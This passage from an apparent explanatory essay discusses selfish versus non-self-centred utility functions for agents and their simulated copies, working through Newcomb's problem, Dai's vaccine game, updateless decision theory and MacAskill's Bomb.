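Averaging the values instead of adding them gives the same figures as EDT, about 0.201 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", so "not sim" is better. If we count only what X gets, "sim" is better again, by 1 to 0.9. All of these functions evaluate whole histories, so leaving out the "you are here" mark doesn't by itself determine which button X should press.

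### The man who wants to be king

In the same discussion, a reader imagined a man called D who wants to be king of the universe and is about to step into a copying machine. D's utility function adds 1,000 to any outcome in which "I am king". His copy, D2, would have the same function, but D2's "I" would refer to D2, so D would have created a rival. If D changes the words to "D is king" before he is copied, D2 will want D to be king. D has a selfish reason to make this change, which is why Armstrong calls selfishness unstable.

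The reader then objected that D might step into the machine and find that he is D2, in which case he won't become king, even if D does.

D2 would not regret this, because after the change he wants D to be king. Only D could object, before he enters the machine, and whether he would depends on whom he cares about then. Suppose D has a 30 per cent chance of the throne if both men work for him, and each man has a 20 per cent chance if they compete. If D cares only about the man who keeps his present body, the change raises his chance from 20 to 30 per cent. If he thinks he is equally likely to become either man, it lowers his chance from 20 to 15 per cent. He might then prefer the goal "D or D2 is king", which would let the two men compete or cooperate, depending on which gave the better chance that one of them would rule.

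The name "D" is also ambiguous, since D2 will remember answering to it all his life. Unless someone tells the men which is which, both might honestly try to crown themselves. D needs a description that fits only one of them, such as "the man who walks out of the left-hand booth".

### What the function has to specify

In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding change replaces "I get the million" with "Ruth gets the million". To make that precise, the utility function must contain the following.

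1. *A description of the beneficiary that does not use "I", "here" or "now".* "The woman in this room gets the million" fails, because Ruth and her copy would each apply it to her own room. "The woman whom the predictor scanned at nine o'clock gets the million" picks out the same person for both.
2. *A way to tell the real agent from simulated agents who fit the same description.* "A woman called Ruth opens a box and finds a million dollars" could come true inside the computer if the predictor let the simulation run for another minute and showed it a full box. The scan is a better test, since the predictor scanned only one woman.
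3. *A rule for what counts as the real world.* Suppose a historian of the future is simulating Ruth's whole town, including the predictor. If the function counts only money outside every simulation, Ruth's million is worthless. If it counts money in the world that contains the predictor's computer, the million has its full value.
4. *Weights, if more than one copy counts.* If the function values the simulated agent's hour as well as Ruth's wealth, it needs a rate of exchange between them. It must also settle whether three identical simulated hours count three times as much as one.

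An agent can use such a description without knowing whether it describes the agent itself. Each of Lewis's two gods could want the god on the coldest mountain to have a warm winter without knowing whether he is that god.

A utility function that refers to "the real world" can still be centred on the self. If the simulated agent takes the phrase to mean "the world around me", it will value the money in its simulated room. A rule that counts only money outside every simulation avoids this, and it can still guide someone who suspects that her own world is simulated. If Ruth's whole town is a simulation, the rule gives both of her choices a value of zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which is better. She can therefore choose as though her world were not simulated, unless she is certain that it is.

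### Such a function can still be selfish

Ruth could want only the woman scanned at nine o'clock to be rich, which is ordinary greed expressed in the third person. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* pointed out that a utility function can be centred on one individual even if the agent is someone else, and another asked about an agent that its beneficiary carries in a backpack. A device in Ruth's backpack, built to make Ruth rich, would have no interests of its own. A simulated agent that wants only the scanned woman to be rich is much like this device.

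"All of Ruth's copies fare well" is also non-self-centred, and it can give different advice. Suppose that if the simulated agent takes one box, the predictor makes 1,000 more copies, who face no boxes, and gives each an hour of toothache. Suppose also that sparing one person this toothache is worth $2,000. With an even chance of being simulated, a follower of CDT who wants only the scanned woman to be paid still gains $499,500 by one-boxing. For one who gives every copy full weight, the gain from one-boxing is

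0.5 × ($1,000,000 − $2,000,000) − 0.5 × $1,000,

or −$500,500, so she takes both boxes. She would be indifferent if she gave each copy's pain a weight of just under one half.

Wei Dai makes a similar point about *updateless decision theory*, which he proposed. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and its utility function is defined over whole histories. Dai says this function can value some copies of the agent more than others, as long as the agent's observations never change the function.

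### When it stops mattering which copy you are

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai describes a game in which an agent's credence about who it is does not affect its choice. Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the clone. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine.

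Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. A person who cares only about her own immunity has no reason to prefer any button, since each gives her an even chance. If she wants at least one of the two to be immune, C is certain to succeed, while A and B each have an even chance of failing.

Dai points out that "this immunises me with vaccine A" has no definite value here, because its value depends on what the other person receives. "This immunises both of us with vaccine A" does have a definite value, and it describes the result equally well from either room, so you don't need a credence about which room you are in.

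He sees this as a problem for the axiom of independence, a standard assumption behind expected utility. Under this axiom, your preference between two results in one possible situation should not depend on what would happen in another. That is sensible if only one situation is actual, but in Dai's game both rooms exist, and what happens in one affects what you want in the other.

Neal's chooser in Newcomb's problem also has a utility function that is not centred on the self, but still needs the credence *p*, because CDT evaluates one agent's act at a time. Dai instead assumes that both people press the same button. If Ruth and her copy likewise evaluated one choice for both of them, they would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and would not need *p*. So the credence is unnecessary only when a utility function over whole histories is combined with the assumption that the copies act alike.

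### One utility function for every position

Cooper and colleagues value the end states of a problem with a function *u* that is not centred on the self. In Newcomb's problem, its values can be the four amounts that the real agent might take home.

To find CDT's value for an act, they take each state *s* at which the agent might be choosing and work out the expected value of *u* at the end of the process if the agent performs the act there. They multiply this by the agent's credence that it is at *s*, then add up the results for all the states.

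The agent's position therefore affects the consequences of its act and the weight they receive, but not *u*. To model an egoist, we would have to let *u* depend on *s* as well as the ending, which would make *u* a function over pairs again.

This matters in the case of the bank-robbing twins, where Cooper and colleagues first give payoffs for both Dorothea and Theodora but keep only Dorothea's in their formal version. If a simulated Dorothea whose choice determined one of Theodora's decisions adopted Theodora's interests, testifying would gain her 2 whenever Theodora's other decision was to keep silent, and would not lower her payoff otherwise. The real Dorothea also gains 2 by testifying, so no version of her would have a reason to cooperate.

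A single utility function seems natural when the predictor does not literally simulate anyone, because a forecast has no wants that could conflict with the agent's. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even without a simulation, an agent might identify with the prediction because it will match what the agent does. But a conscious simulation might have wants that conflict with the agent's, so giving both the same utility function is a substantial assumption about what the simulation wants.

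### How three selfish designs would treat the simulated agent

People may not have utility functions over whole histories. *Where do selfish values come from?* gives three designs for a selfish agent, any of which could describe what people have instead. A simulated agent would behave differently under each design.

The simplest design makes utility depend only on what the agent perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises its own reward. This kind of function is self-centred, because a single history can contain many streams of perceptions and the function counts only the agent's own. Like the pleasure-seeker, a simulated agent of this kind has a weight of concern *k* of 0 and no reason to take one box. AIXI itself could not suspect that it was the simulated agent because, as a commenter explains, it considers only worlds that a computer program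 could generate, and no program can reproduce AIXI.

Another commenter saw nothing mysterious in human selfishness, since each of us feels only our own pleasures and pains. But people also want things they will never perceive. Someone in the same discussion cares how many ducks live on the pond near his childhood home. He wants there to be many ducks. If he only wanted to believe there were, a drug that made him believe it would be enough.

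Another design gives the agent a fixed utility function over the world, with a detailed description of the agent built in. The scan would copy this description along with everything else in Ruth's mind. If the description is "the woman born in a certain hospital on a certain day", it fits Ruth and not the simulated agent, which then has a *k* of 1 and takes one box. If the description is "anyone with this personality and these memories", it fits both, and the function needs weights.

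People may not need to be born with such a description. A commenter suggested that a person's past brain state could serve as one, since the person can learn a good deal about it from memories and other people's accounts. Ruth's copy could identify the woman who fell asleep at nine o'clock this way, but it would still have to decide which of her successors to care about.

In the remaining design, the agent starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about those who have not observed what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem, Ruth and her copy make exactly the same observations until they choose, although Ruth makes hers two hours later. If the agent counts later observations as well as earlier ones, the copy still cares about Ruth, so it takes one box.

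The same rule explains why this agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, even if it suspects that it is simulated. It has observed tails, whereas the person who might collect the million has observed heads, so it no longer cares about that person. In Newcomb's problem, the copy would likewise stop caring whether Ruth got the money if it noticed a flicker on the wall that Ruth would never see.

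### What a function over whole histories leaves out

Dai also gives a version of Bomb, a problem from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which a function over whole histories leads to a choice that many people would find wrong. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100 and Left is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in Left.

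Suppose the predictor made its forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent also saw a bomb. An agent who sees the bomb then can't tell whether he is real. If he cares only about himself, he can reason that his choice matters to him only if he is real, because the simulation ends as soon as he chooses. If he is real, taking Left will burn him to death, so he should take Right and pay the $100. Dai considers this the intuitively correct answer.

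Updateless decision theory recommends Left. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when he sees a bomb will almost always find no bomb in the real box and save $100. He will die only once in a trillion trillion times. The theory's utility function can distinguish the two agents by description, since only the real one can burn, but it can't give extra weight to whichever of them is "me".

The conflict depends on what the simulated agent sees. If it saw no bomb, an agent who did see one would know that he was real and that the predictor had made its rare mistake. Dai says that he should then take Right, and that updateless decision theory gives the same answer.

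A commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking Left before he opened his eyes. On this view, Right seems correct only because he failed to make a commitment that would have benefited him. Dai agreed that the commitment would be worth making. But the person could say that he had not made it, and that taking Right was now rational given his selfish values. Dai did not know how to answer this without showing that those values were mistaken.

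The commenter agreed and suggested that the person could adopt a new utility function once he had seen the bomb. This function would cover whole histories but count only copies who had made no commitment and had seen a bomb, and the commenter thought it would lead him to take Right. Dai found no error in this but said the person would no longer be selfish in the original sense. His new selfishness might seem alien to him, so he could reasonably want much more time to think about it. He probably couldn't make the change binding anyway, since people have no reliable way to rewrite their own values.

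Dai sees little point in building an AI whose values depend on which copy it is, so he does not think the conflict matters much for AI. People plausibly do have such values, and he thinks a decision theory for people should perhaps accommodate them.

Another commenter thought the dispute over cases like Bomb was mainly about values, with followers of CDT caring only about themselves and opponents of CDT caring about all copies of themselves. Dai called this a fair point but thought substantial questions about decision theory remained.

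Bomb itself supports him, because a follower of CDT who cares fully about the real agent could settle on either box. If the follower expects to take Right, the real agent will see a bomb too, so he gives himself an even chance of being real and won't risk burning to death to save $100. If he expects to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so he is almost certainly simulated if he sees one. He can then take Left, which leaves the real box without a bomb and saves the real agent $100.
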